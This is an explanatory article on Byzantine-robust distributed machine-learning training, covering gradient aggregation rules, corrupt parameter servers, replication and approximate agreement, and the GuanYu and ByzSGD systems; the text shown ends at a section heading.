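# Distributed training that tolerates Byzantine parameter servers as well as Byzantine workers

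## Training with a parameter server, and what a corrupt server can do

Distributed training means fitting one machine-learning model using many machines. Usually, a group of workers hold the training data and calculate how the model should change, while one machine, the parameter server (server for short), stores the model and makes the changes. Byzantine-robust training aims to produce a good model even when some machines behave arbitrarily, through a fault or because an attacker has taken them over. Most of the research is about protecting an honest server from bad workers. A smaller body of work, which began in 2019 at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, also allows for bad servers. Its early systems, GuanYu, LiuBei and ByzSGD, keep several copies of the server so that training does not depend on any single one.

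### The training loop

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written θ. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, train an image classifier with 1,310,922 of them, which is small by present standards. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the model does on the training data. The gradient of L is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, so training moves θ a little way against the gradient, over and over. An exact gradient would need a pass through all the data. Practitioners therefore use stochastic gradient descent (SGD): at step t they draw a small random sample, a mini-batch, compute a gradient gₜ on that sample alone, and set

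θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ gₜ

where the learning rate ηₜ fixes the length of the step. The vector gₜ is noisy but right on average.

A mini-batch gradient is an average over separate examples, so the work divides easily among machines. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, the paper that introduced ByzSGD, describe the standard step as two rounds of messages:

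1. The server sends the current model θₜ to every worker.
2. Each worker computes a gradient at θₜ on its share of the mini-batch and sends the gradient back.

The server then averages the gradients and applies the update. Every message is as large as the model, which can be several hundred megabytes. The network is usually the bottleneck, so a defence that adds messages slows training.

Federated learning uses much the same loop, with hospitals, banks or phones as the workers, called clients. A client often takes several SGD steps before reporting back, and its raw data never leave it. In both settings workers communicate only with the server, so each worker sees only its own data and whatever model the server sends it.

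### Byzantine machines, slow machines and stale gradients

The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. A Byzantine machine may do anything. The definition includes crashes, software bugs, faulty hardware, lost messages and hacked machines. It also includes a worker that runs the algorithm correctly on data with false labels. Every other machine is called honest.

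Proofs that a method works usually assume that a single adversary controls all the Byzantine machines. El-Mhamdi and colleagues let this adversary read the full training data and every packet on the network. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019), the LiuBei paper, adds unlimited computing power and a private network over which the corrupt machines coordinate. Few real attackers have all that, but a proof against such an adversary does not depend on the attacker lacking information. The adversary can send messages only from the machines it controls, or keep those machines silent. Machines authenticate the source of each message, so the adversary cannot impersonate an honest worker or invent extra workers. The defenders know an upper bound on the number of Byzantine machines, but not which ones they are.

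A server cannot always tell whether a silent worker has failed. A synchronous network has a known upper bound on message delay, so the server can treat a worker that misses the deadline as failed and go on. An asynchronous network has no such bound, and a silent worker may be honest but slow. If f_w of the n_w workers may be Byzantine, the server in an asynchronous network can wait for at most n_w − f_w replies, because waiting for more could block it forever if the Byzantine workers never answer. Some of the missing replies may be honest ones, and all f_w Byzantine workers may be among those that answered.

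In synchronous training, the machines share a step counter, and only gradients that workers computed at θₜ go into θₜ₊₁. In asynchronous training, the server updates the model as soon as any gradient returns. The drawback is what *dSTAR* (2024) calls "stale gradients", which workers computed from outdated parameters.

A method that tolerates Byzantine servers need not train asynchronously. ByzSGD assumes no bound on delays, but each of its updates uses only gradients from the same step. Methods for asynchronous training, in turn, may trust the server completely. *Zeno++* (2019) is fully asynchronous and accepts arbitrarily stale gradients from any number of Byzantine workers, but it does not cover Byzantine servers. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) allows more than one server but treats them all as one logical unit.

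### Five gradients

Suppose five workers each return a gradient with two entries. Four are honest and send (1, 3), (2, 6), (3, 2) and (2, 5), whose average is (2, 4). An adversary controls the fifth worker and wants to reverse the model's update, which requires an average of (−2, −4). The honest gradients add up to (8, 16), so the adversary sends 5 × (−2, −4) − (8, 16) = (−18, −36). The server averages the five gradients, gets (−2, −4), and moves the model uphill by as much as it should have moved it downhill.

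*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a server combines gradients using a weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, one Byzantine worker that knows the other inputs can make the output any vector it chooses. So the server needs a gradient aggregation rule, a function that turns many gradients, some of them from Byzantine workers, into one usable gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) points out that resistance alone isn't enough, because a server that always outputs zero is immune to every Byzantine worker but learns nothing.

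The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each entry separately. The first entries in order are −18, 1, 2, 2, 3 and the second entries are −36, 2, 3, 5, 6, so the result is (2, 3), a vector that no worker sent. As long as fewer than half of the inputs are hostile, the adversary can shift each median only within the range of the honest values in that position.

Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) considers every subset of n − f inputs, where n is the number of inputs and f is the number that may be hostile. It averages the subset whose largest pairwise distance is smallest. Here each subset has four members. The largest distance in {A, B, C, D} is √17, about 4.1, between B and C. Every subset that contains the hostile vector has a pair more than 45 apart, so MDA picks {A, B, C, D} and returns (2, 4), the average of the honest gradients.

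A cleverer adversary would send a vector close to the honest ones. Suppose the fifth worker sends (2, 1) instead. The subset {A, C, D, (2, 1)} has a diameter of 4, slightly less than √17, so MDA discards the honest vector B and includes the malicious one in the average.

| Rule | Fifth input (−18, −36) | Fifth input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−2, −4) | (2, 3.4) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
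| MDA | (2, 4) | (2, 2.75) |

MDA does worse than the plain average in the last column, but its error is bounded, unlike the plain average's. When fewer than half of the inputs are hostile, the subset MDA keeps always contains an honest gradient and is never wider than the honest group. Any hostile vector in the subset is therefore no further from an honest gradient than the width of the honest group.

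Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, scores each input by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the input with the lowest score. When the hostile vector is (−18, −36) and each input is scored on two neighbours, D scores 6, A 10, B 11, C 15 and the hostile vector 3,767, so Krum returns D. Multi-Krum averages the m inputs with the lowest scores. With m = 2, it averages D and A and returns (1.5, 4). In their original version, Blanchard and colleagues pick one vector, remove it, and score the rest again. They also mention a simpler variant that scores once and keeps the best m, but leave its proof open. Later authors mostly use "Multi-Krum" for the simpler variant, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proves robustness for a slightly altered form of it.

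Median and MDA work with as few as n = 2f + 1 inputs. Krum's original guarantee needs at least n = 2f + 3, which five inputs with one hostile just satisfy. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) had to leave Krum and Multi-Krum out of its experiments on a heart-disease dataset with four participants. MDA needs the most computation because the number of subsets grows quickly, from five in the example above to 38,760 for 20 workers of which 6 may be hostile. Blanchard and colleagues considered the smallest-diameter idea in 2017 and rejected it for that reason. ByzSGD later used it anyway, since it tolerates noisier honest gradients than Krum does.

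### Krum and the medians as history

In *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the conference version of the Krum paper, Blanchard et al. (2017) argue that Krum is the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed SGD. They also show why a more obvious rule fails. Choosing the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others tolerates one Byzantine worker but not two. One can send a vector distant enough to shift the centre of the whole group, and the other can send a vector at the new centre, which the rule then selects. For this reason, Krum counts only the distances from each vector to its nearest neighbours.

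A year later Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, studied median rules for a harsher setting in which the adversary may corrupt different entries in different workers' gradients. Krum fails there because it always returns one of its inputs whole, and every input may contain a bad entry. The coordinate-wise median works as long as honest values are the majority in each position. They trained a digit classifier with 20 workers and replaced 6 of the gradients with large random noise. Averaging failed, while the median rules and Krum withstood the attack. Krum was among the slowest to converge, even in runs without any attack, as one would expect from a rule that uses one worker's gradient and discards the others.

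A weakness of the early proofs is that they assume all workers draw their data from the same source. When honest workers hold different data, their gradients spread out and hostile gradients are harder to detect. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), Krum may then jump between honest subgroups or mistake a well-placed attack for the consensus, and coordinate-wise rules can accept a vector whose deviation is small in each entry but large overall. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* gives a more extreme example, a medical dataset with six participating centres in which one centre holds 53.4% of the data. If the server weights each centre's update by its data volume, the weighted median equals the largest centre's update, even if that centre is the attacker.

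Current theory analyzes rules together instead of one at a time. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, rate rules by a single number from earlier work, κ. A rule has robustness κ if its squared distance from the honest average is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest inputs from that average. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for five inputs with one hostile. In the worked example, the honest gradients lie at an average squared distance of 3 from their average, (2, 4). The median's output, (2, 3), is at a squared distance of 1, a ratio of 1/3. Under the first attack, the plain average is at a squared distance of 80, a ratio of almost 27, and a larger attack could have made that ratio arbitrarily large. Ruan and colleagues also prove that if workers send a running average of their recent gradients (momentum), the error due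 to mini-batch noise goes away, while the error due to differences between workers' data remains and is unavoidable for this kind of algorithm. Krum and its relatives are still used as baselines, and theorists are still improving their guarantees. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) gives new bounds for Multi-Krum that hold whenever n > 2f.

### When the server is corrupt

All of these rules are code that runs on the server. If the adversary controls the server, the code need not run.

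If all five workers in the earlier example are honest, a corrupt server receives five good gradients, but it can ignore them and set θₜ₊₁ to any vector the adversary chooses. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues put it, such a machine "can write whatever it wants to the final model". A corrupt worker has this power over a step only if the server uses a plain average, whereas a corrupt server has it under every aggregation rule, however many workers are honest. The workers cannot check the aggregate, because recomputing it takes everyone's gradients and each worker has only its own. The adversary can also let every training step run correctly and replace the model after the last one.

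A corrupt server can also equivocate, which means sending different messages to recipients who should all receive the same one. The training loop has the server broadcast θₜ, but on most networks a broadcast is a separate message to each worker, and nothing in the loop ensures that those messages match. For example, a model with one parameter and the loss (θ − 3)²/2 has the gradient θ − 3. If the true model is at θ = 0, every honest gradient is −3, which pushes θ up towards 3. But if the server sends θ = 0 to two workers and θ = 6 to two others, all four compute honestly and return −3, −3, 3 and 3, which average to zero. If these workers also report to other, honest servers, those servers stop making progress. A robust aggregation rule does not help them, because every gradient they receive comes from an honest worker.

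The best-documented use of equivocation so far is an attack on privacy. In secure aggregation, clients add random masks to their updates, and the masks cancel in the sum, so the server learns the total but no individual update. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) attributes a weakness in this protection to the server's control over which model it sends to each client. *Flamingo* (2023) gives an example with three clients. The server chooses the models for clients 1 and 2 so that their results cancel when added, which leaves client 3's result as the total. The paper adopts a low-overhead remedy in which each client mixes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the model it received into the seed of its masks. If two clients hold different models, the masks no longer cancel and the server gets noise. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025),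 a survey, likewise recommends that clients verify they hold the same model. This check catches a server that sends different models to different clients, but not one that sends every client the same bad model.

### The honest-server assumption today

The assumption that the parameter server is reliable was explicit from the beginning, in a footnote to the 2017 Krum paper. The footnote refers readers who worry about the server's reliability to state machine replication, the classical method of running several identical copies of a machine. Few researchers followed that up, and in 2019 El-Mhamdi and colleagues wrote that all earlier work on Byzantine-resilient learning had assumed that the central server was always honest and never failed.

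Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps the assumption that the server is honest, often without comment. Ergisi and colleagues adopt what they call the strongest adversarial model, in which clients know everything and collude, but the server still applies the rule as written. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, also assume one honest parameter server and up to a given number of Byzantine clients, as do Ruan and colleagues. The pseudocode in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) lets a Byzantine client upload any vector but does not cover a server that departs from its instructions. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing robust methods, describes federated learning as clients sending updates to a "central trusted server".

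Some methods trust the server to hold clean data as well as to aggregate updates. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, have the server measure the loss of each client's model on a trusted dataset, split the losses into a low and a high cluster, and average only the models in the low cluster. The scheme needs just one honest client besides the server. They suggest that an honest client could take the server's role, but someone would first have to know which client is honest. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the server trains briefly on a small trusted dataset each round and uses the result as the reference direction for the clients' updates. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server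 Learning*, give the server 900 examples, synthetic or from another source, and treat it as an "honest learner". In some of their experiments, this kept accuracy up with more than half of the clients malicious. No rule that uses only the clients' vectors can guarantee that, but the gain depends entirely on the server being honest, because a corrupt server could choose any reference direction.

Objections to these methods tend to concern the data. *FL-OA* (2026) describes the need for a clean dataset at the server as a practical obstacle, and is inspired by a scheme in which a third party holds the dataset and helps the server audit updates. That scheme shifts part of the trust to the third party, but the server still combines the updates.

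The assumption that the server is reliable may have lasted partly because research has focused on two other threats. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) describes both as well studied, each with its own defences: a server that follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct clients' data, and clients that send corrupt updates. Neither covers a server that sabotages the model. Two papers from 2026 do consider such a server. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) notes that robust rules filter updates at a central server, while decentralised training removes the server and replicates the training signal without filtering it. *EIFL* (2026), whose subject is an untrusted server, cites ten robust aggregation schemes and says they assume a reliable server.

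## Replicated servers: exact agreement, approximate agreement and how many are needed

State machine replication, the method in the Krum paper's footnote, makes several servers appear to be one server that never fails. GuanYu, LiuBei and ByzSGD also replicate the server, but their copies agree only approximately. The EPFL group that designed all three argues that exact copies add too much overhead when every update is as large as the model, and that training doesn't need them.

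### State machine replication

Schneider's 1990 tutorial *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* defines a state machine as a program whose outputs depend only on the sequence of requests it processes. Copies that start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order therefore give the same answers. If at most f of 2f + 1 copies are Byzantine, the majority answer is correct. The hard part is coordinating the copies, which Schneider splits into agreement, meaning that every honest copy receives every request, and order, meaning that they all process the requests in the same sequence.

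A parameter server fits this scheme easily. Its state is the model θ, and a request is "carry out step t with these gradients". Every honest replica applies the same aggregation rule to the same gradients and gets the same θₜ₊₁. A worker asks all the replicas for the model and keeps the version that most of them return. The honest replicas outvote a corrupt one, so it cannot alter the model or make different workers accept different models.

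Schneider points out that replicas can relax the order requirement when requests commute, that is, when the result is the same in any sequence. This removes most of the ordering problem here, because the median, MDA and the plain average all ignore the order of their inputs, and the step counter already puts the steps in sequence. The replicas must still agree on which gradients belong to step t.

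In an asynchronous network, honest servers will often use different sets of gradients. Suppose the five workers of the earlier example send their gradients to two honest servers, each of which waits for four gradients and takes the coordinate-wise median. Server 1 receives the gradients from A, B, C and D first and gets a median of (2, 4). B's message reaches server 2 late, so server 2 uses the gradients from A, C and D and the fifth worker's gradient, (2, 1), and gets (2, 2.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, the two models now differ by 0.15 in their second parameter, although both servers followed their instructions.

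Rounding causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Replicas that compare their models bit by bit need to compute every sum in the same order, and in practice probably need to use the same software and type of processor.

### What exact copies cost

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reject this method for training because the replicas would have to keep exchanging, and sometimes resending, gradients and models. The largest model in their experiments, the image classifier ResNet-200, has 62,697,610 parameters and takes up 239.2 MB. If 20 workers train it with five servers, each worker sends one gradient to each server, for a total of 100 gradients per step. The crudest way to ensure that all the servers hold the same gradients is for each server to forward everything it receives to the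 other four. That adds 400 messages, or about 96 GB, to every step.

The bandwidth argument against exact agreement is weaker than it looks. The servers can compare hashes of the gradients, about 32 bytes each, and forward a whole gradient only when some server lacks it. A Byzantine worker can force some forwarding by sending its gradient to only some of the servers, but only for its own gradient. When nothing goes wrong, the only large messages are the 100 gradients that the workers send anyway, and ByzSGD also has every worker send its gradient to every server.

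The delay is a stronger argument against exact replication. Each step needs extra rounds of small messages, and no server can move on until it has every gradient on the common list. The delay may hardly matter inside one data centre, but it could matter a lot between hospitals on slow connections. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare ByzSGD with ordinary TensorFlow, which tolerates no Byzantine machines, so their measurements don't show how much time ByzSGD saves over exact replication.

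In the LiuBei paper, El Mhamdi and colleagues accept that state machine replication would work in a synchronous network, but they object to the number of rounds per step and to the need for several workers to process the same batch of data, which is a problem when the data are private. The second objection applies only to systems that detect bad gradients by computing each one several times and comparing the results. Schneider lists two ways to cope with faulty clients, replicating them or programming the service defensively. A robust aggregation rule is a form of defensive programming, so an operator who uses one can replicate the server without duplicating any worker's data.

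### A committee that votes on every step

Some training systems do run consensus, and many of them build on a blockchain, a log that a group of machines extends only after agreeing on the new entries. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) treats blockchains as one of three families of solutions. The other two are filtering (the robust rules of the previous section) and coding, in which workers compute gradients redundantly.

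A committee of four servers, of which one may be Byzantine, could run a training step like this:

1. Each worker sends its gradient to all four members.
2. One member, the leader, proposes a list of hashes, one for each gradient that should count in this step.
3. The other members check the list, fetch any gradient they lack, and sign. A list with three signatures, the leader's included, is final.
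4. Every member applies the aggregation rule to the listed gradients and signs a hash of the new model.
5. Each worker downloads the model from any one member, together with two signatures on its hash.

Three signatures are enough in step 3 because any two groups of three out of four members share at least two members. At least one of those two is honest, and an honest member signs only one list per step, so two different lists cannot both become final. In general, with 3f + 1 members and 2f + 1 signatures, any two groups of signers share at least f + 1 members. Two signatures are enough in step 5 because at least one comes from an honest member, who computed the model from the final list.

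A Byzantine leader can stall the committee by proposing nothing, or by proposing different lists to different members so that none gets three signatures. The others must then replace the leader, and they need another round of votes to ensure that the new leader cannot undo a list that was already final. Most of the complexity of real consensus protocols comes from this case.

Exact agreement reduces how much each worker has to download, an advantage that the EPFL papers don't discuss at length. In the committee, a worker downloads one model and checks it with two short signatures. In asynchronous ByzSGD, a worker must download models from several servers at every step and take their median. No signature scheme could avoid these extra downloads, because each honest server holds a slightly different model and there is no common hash to sign.

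### Whether an asynchronous network rules out consensus

The group objects to exact replication in asynchronous networks for reasons beyond its overhead. The GuanYu paper calls it impossible there, and the later ByzSGD paper more carefully calls exact consensus impractical and "sometimes" impossible. This rests on a theorem that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985).

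The theorem is about an easy version of the problem. Each machine starts with a 0 or a 1. All machines that decide must choose the same value, and both values must be possible outcomes, so a protocol can't just always choose 0. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but after any delay and in any order. No machine lies, and at most one stops working, but the others can't tell whether it has stopped or is slow. Fischer and colleagues prove that every deterministic protocol still has a possible run in which no machine ever decides.

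The proof follows the system through states from which both outcomes are still possible, which I will call open.

 

At least one starting state must be open, meaning that either decision is still possible. The possible starting states can be arranged in a line so that neighbours differ in only one machine's input. If none were open, a state that always leads to 0 would be next to one that always leads to 1 somewhere in the line. If the machine whose input differs between these two states stops before it sends anything, the remaining machines cannot distinguish the states. They therefore decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.

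An open state can also always lead to another open state, whichever message is due for delivery next. Otherwise, at some point a single machine's next step would settle the outcome. If that machine stopped just then, the others would have to decide without it, which Fischer and colleagues show leads to a contradiction. Some sequence of delays can therefore keep the system open forever, even though every message eventually arrives.

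The timing of the failure matters. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that always reaches a decision if some machines are dead from the start, provided that a majority are alive and no machine dies during the run.

"Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process" notes that its result does not rule out solving such problems in practice. It suggests either making assumptions about timing or requiring termination only "with probability 1". By 1985 other researchers had already made progress on both. Machines that toss coins can reach consensus in an asynchronous network, because endless runs still exist but have probability zero. Practical replication protocols instead make assumptions about timing. They keep the replicas consistent however long messages take, and need reasonably prompt messages only to make progress.

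The impossibility result applies to deterministic protocols that must always finish, so it is not a sufficient reason to give up state machine replication. ByzSGD's own guarantee has comparable gaps. Its proof shows that the honest servers' models draw together in expectation, and it assumes that every pattern of message deliveries has some minimum probability and that no network split between honest servers lasts forever. If those conditions are acceptable, a consensus protocol that finishes with probability one should be too, and the case against consensus in training has to rest on its overhead.

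### Approximate agreement

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues studied a weaker goal in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986). Each machine starts with a real number. Every honest machine must eventually stop with an output such that

- any two honest outputs are within ε of each other, where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance, and
- every honest output lies within the range of the honest machines' starting values.

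The second condition rules out the trivial solution in which every machine outputs zero. Unlike exact agreement, approximate agreement can be achieved by a deterministic protocol in an asynchronous network. The impossibility proof for exact agreement depends on a moment when one machine's step determines whether the outcome is 0 or 1, and approximate agreement has no such moment. A machine that proceeds without a late reply ends up with a slightly different number, which still satisfies the definition.

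In each round of these protocols, every machine sends its current value to the others, waits for n − f values, discards the f lowest and the f highest, and moves to a point among those left. Any hostile value that remains lies between two honest ones. If each round halves the spread between honest machines, ten rounds reduce it from 10 to below 0.01.

In a synchronous network without signed messages, approximate agreement needs at least 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f Byzantine ones, the same as exact agreement. Early algorithms for asynchronous networks needed 5f + 1. In 2004, Ittai Abraham, Yonatan Amit and Danny Dolev reduced this to 3f + 1, the lowest number possible, by having machines relay and cross-check the values they receive, which takes additional messages.

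These counts are for single numbers, but a model has millions, so "within the range of the honest inputs" can mean two things. Under the strict reading, the output must be a weighted average of the honest models, with no negative weights. Under the loose reading, each entry must only lie between the lowest and highest honest values for that entry. The coordinate-wise median satisfies only the loose reading. For example, if three honest servers hold (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), which is not a weighted average of the three because the entries of any such average add up to 1.

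The strict reading is impractical for machine learning. Suppose a machine receives three points in a plane, one of which may be hostile, and cannot tell which. Any two of them could be the honest ones, so a safe output must lie on the line segment between each pair. If the points form a triangle, no point lies on all three sides. For vectors with d entries, a machine needs (d + 1)f + 1 replies to guarantee that a safe point exists. In an asynchronous network, f machines may not answer, so the total required is (d + 2)f + 1 machines. The small classifier mentioned at the beginning has 1,310,922 parameters, so it would need 1,310,925 servers to tolerate one Byzantine server.

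GuanYu and ByzSGD therefore use the median and accept the loose reading. This does little harm as long as the honest models are close together, because a vector whose entries each lie between nearly equal values is close to every honest model. If the honest models drift far apart, the median can resemble none of them.

### Why training may need no more than this

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that training with Byzantine servers and workers is an easier problem than consensus. A bank's servers must agree on the exact balance of an account, but training only has to produce a model that predicts well, and many slightly different models do that equally well. Their method lets the honest servers' models diverge a little and then pulls them back together.

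This is plausible because the loss is smooth. The proof assumes that the gradient is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant l, two models a distance δ apart have gradients at most lδ apart. In the earlier example with the loss (θ − 3)²/2, l is 1. If one honest server holds θ = 0 and another holds θ = 0.1, workers who use the two models compute gradients of −3 and −2.9, and both push θ up towards 3. The equivocating server in that example used models 6 apart to make the gradients cancel. Mini-batch gradients are noisy, so a discrepancy much smaller than the noise has little effect. A large l weakens the argument, since even small differences between models could then produce very different gradients.

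Giving up exact copies has other drawbacks. Training ends with several nearly equal models instead of one, and a user who downloads from a single server may get a Byzantine server's model, so the user has to collect several and take the median. Some secure aggregation schemes check for equivocation by comparing hashes of the model, and this check stops working because clients with models from different honest servers would get different hashes. An auditor who reruns the training also cannot expect to reproduce any server's model bit for bit.

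### Counting the machines

In an asynchronous network with n servers, up to f of them Byzantine, a machine can wait for only n − f replies, and f of those may come from Byzantine servers. The honest replies are guaranteed to outnumber the Byzantine ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1. With three servers, one of them possibly Byzantine, a worker can count on only two replies, and if the two models differ, it cannot tell which one to trust.

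GuanYu needs so many machines because a slow machine can't be distinguished from a silent one. El Mhamdi and colleagues explain the number by citing Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, whose theorem rests on the same fact, but the number doesn't depend on the theorem itself.

Asynchronous ByzSGD needs 3f_w + 1 workers, which matches this minimum. GuanYu needs 3f + 3 machines in each role. Because f of them may not answer, that leaves 2f + 3 replies, the number of inputs that Krum needs.

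ByzSGD requires 3f_s + 2 servers, one more than the minimum, because its median step can fail with fewer. Suppose one of four servers is Byzantine and the three honest ones hold the values 0, 4 and 10. Each honest server takes the median of its own value and the first two it receives. The Byzantine server sends a very low number to the server at 0, which takes the median of that number, its own 0 and one larger honest value, and so stays at 0. A very high number keeps the server at 10 in place in the same way. The Byzantine server can repeat this forever, so the honest servers' values never converge. The protocols that work with 3f + 1 machines need their extra messages to prevent this.

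Suppose there is a fifth server and the honest values are 0, 4, 6 and 10. Each server now takes the median of four values, which is the average of the middle two. If the server at 0 sees the Byzantine server's very low number, its own 0 and two honest values of at least 4, it moves to 2 or higher. Similarly, the server at 10 moves to 8 or lower. Whatever the Byzantine server sends and whichever replies arrive first, all four honest servers end up between 2 and 8. But if two honest servers hold 0 and the other two hold 10, an unlucky pattern of deliveries can leave all four values unchanged, which is why ByzSGD's proof needs its assumption about delivery patterns.

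El-Mhamdi and colleagues give inconsistent minimums for the number of servers. The main text requires 3f_s + 2, but the list of notations in an appendix has 3f_s + 1. The same appendix requires a quorum of at least 2f_s + 2 and at most n_s − f_s replies, which is possible only with at least 3f_s + 2 servers. A diagram shows four servers, one of them Byzantine, and nine workers, three of them Byzantine, which is one machine too few in each role. Anyone building the system should use the larger figures.

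In a synchronous network, a machine that waits until the deadline hears from every honest machine, so n = 2f + 1 machines are enough for an honest majority. The synchronous designs therefore require 2f_w + 1 workers. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that robust aggregation of models likewise needs only more than 2f_s servers. That keeps a worker's median within the range of the honest models, but it does not bring the servers' models closer together. Suppose two honest servers hold 0 and 10, and a third, Byzantine server sends 0 to the first and 10 to the second. The honest servers' medians are again 0 and 10, however often they repeat the exchange. With 2f_s + 1 servers, a design needs something else to limit the drift, such as signed messages that servers forward to each other to detect equivocation.

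LiuBei and synchronous ByzSGD use more than 3f_s servers to reduce communication. To take a median of models, a worker must contact all the servers at every step. In these two designs, a worker usually downloads one model and tests it, and the test works only if fewer than a third of the servers are Byzantine. El Mhamdi and colleagues accepted the extra servers because they regard communication as the bottleneck.

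| System | Network | Servers | Workers | Smallest system for f_s = 1, f_w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuanYu | asynchronous | 3f_s + 3 | 3f_w + 3 | 6 servers, 12 workers |
| ByzSGD | asynchronous | 3f_s + 2 | 3f_w + 1 | 5 servers, 10 workers |
| ByzSGD | synchronous | 3f_s + 2 | 2f_w + 1 | 5 servers, 7 workers |
| LiuBei | synchronous | 3f_s + 1 | 2f_w + 1 | 4 servers, 7 workers |

The share of Byzantine servers that ByzSGD tolerates approaches one third only for large groups. Five servers tolerate one Byzantine server, or 20 per cent, and 32 tolerate ten, or 31 per cent. Six or seven servers still tolerate only one, and eight tolerate two. An operator can buy more servers, but the number of workers is often fixed. If six hospitals train a model together, asynchronous ByzSGD tolerates one Byzantine hospital and the synchronous version tolerates two. The synchronous figure depends on messages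 arriving on time, since an honest hospital that answers too late counts as failed.

### Checking a single server instead

Instead of replicating the server, a system can keep one and make it prove that it did its job, for example by using secure hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and can sign a statement of which program is running there. Workers check the signature before they send their gradients. This adds little communication, but the workers have to trust the maker of the processor, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such protected areas.

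In the other, cryptographic approach, each worker publishes a hash of its gradient, and the server publishes the new model with a short proof that it applied the agreed rule to the gradients behind those hashes. Checking the proof is fast, but producing it takes far more computation than the aggregation itself. Correct use of median or MDA is harder to prove than that of a plain average, because both rules depend on many comparisons, which proof systems handle much less efficiently than additions.

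Unlike replication, neither method keeps training going if the server crashes or its operator turns it off. A corrupt server can also drop honest workers' messages before they reach the protected program or the proof, and in an asynchronous network it can blame the connection for the delay. Workers still need to compare hashes of the model they received, in case the server ran the program correctly twice on different sets of gradients.

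### Independent failures

All the machine counts assume that at most f servers are Byzantine, but the number of servers is not evidence that this assumption holds. Schneider requires servers that "fail independently" and relies on the physical and electrical isolation of separate processors to achieve this. Such isolation helps against a burnt-out power supply, but not against a bug that all the replicas share or an attacker who has the administrator's password.

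If each server has a 1 per cent chance of becoming Byzantine during a training run and failures are independent, the chance that two or more out of five do so is about 0.1 per cent. Five ByzSGD servers are then roughly ten times safer than a single server. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of an event that corrupts all five at once, such as a malicious software update, the total risk rises to about 1.1 per cent, slightly more than the original risk for a single server.

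A company that runs five identical servers under one administrator cannot guarantee that they will fail independently. Different operators, operating systems and implementations of the aggregation rule would make independent failures more credible. Exact replication makes this variety difficult because the replicas' results must match to the last digit. Approximate agreement tolerates small numerical differences, so its replicas can run on different hardware and software. Five hospitals that each run one server come closer to independent failures than one hospital that runs all five, but their messages must travel between hospitals.

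## GuanYu: medians of models in three rounds of messages

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui, Guirguis and Rouault published GuanYu in May 2019, in *SGD: Decentralized Byzantine Resilience*. They presented it as the first algorithm to tolerate Byzantine servers as well as Byzantine workers, and six months later El Mhamdi and colleagues still described it as the only one. It shares its name with a Chinese general who served the warlord Liu Bei. In June 2020 the group replaced the paper with a heavily revised version, the ByzSGD paper, so readers looking up GuanYu today will probably find ByzSGD first.

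GuanYu runs in an asynchronous network and does not rely on any single machine being correct. Each worker takes the coordinate-wise median of several servers' models to limit the influence of bad servers. The servers aggregate the workers' gradients with Multi-Krum to guard against bad workers, then take a median of one another's models to guard against bad servers.

### One training step

All honest servers start from the same random model. Each training step then has three rounds of messages:

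1. Every server sends its model to every worker. Each worker waits for the first q_s models, takes their coordinate-wise median and computes a mini-batch gradient at that median.
2. Every worker sends its gradient to every server. Each server waits for the first q_w gradients, combines them with Multi-Krum and updates its own model with the result.
3. Every server sends its updated model to every other server. Each server takes the coordinate-wise median of the first q_s models, counting its own, and starts the next step from there.

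The quorums must satisfy 2f_s + 3 ≤ q_s ≤ n_s − f_s and 2f_w + 3 ≤ q_w ≤ n_w − f_w. The upper limits prevent Byzantine machines from stalling training by staying silent. The lower limits keep enough honest replies in every quorum for the median and Multi-Krum to work.

### A step with six servers and eighteen workers

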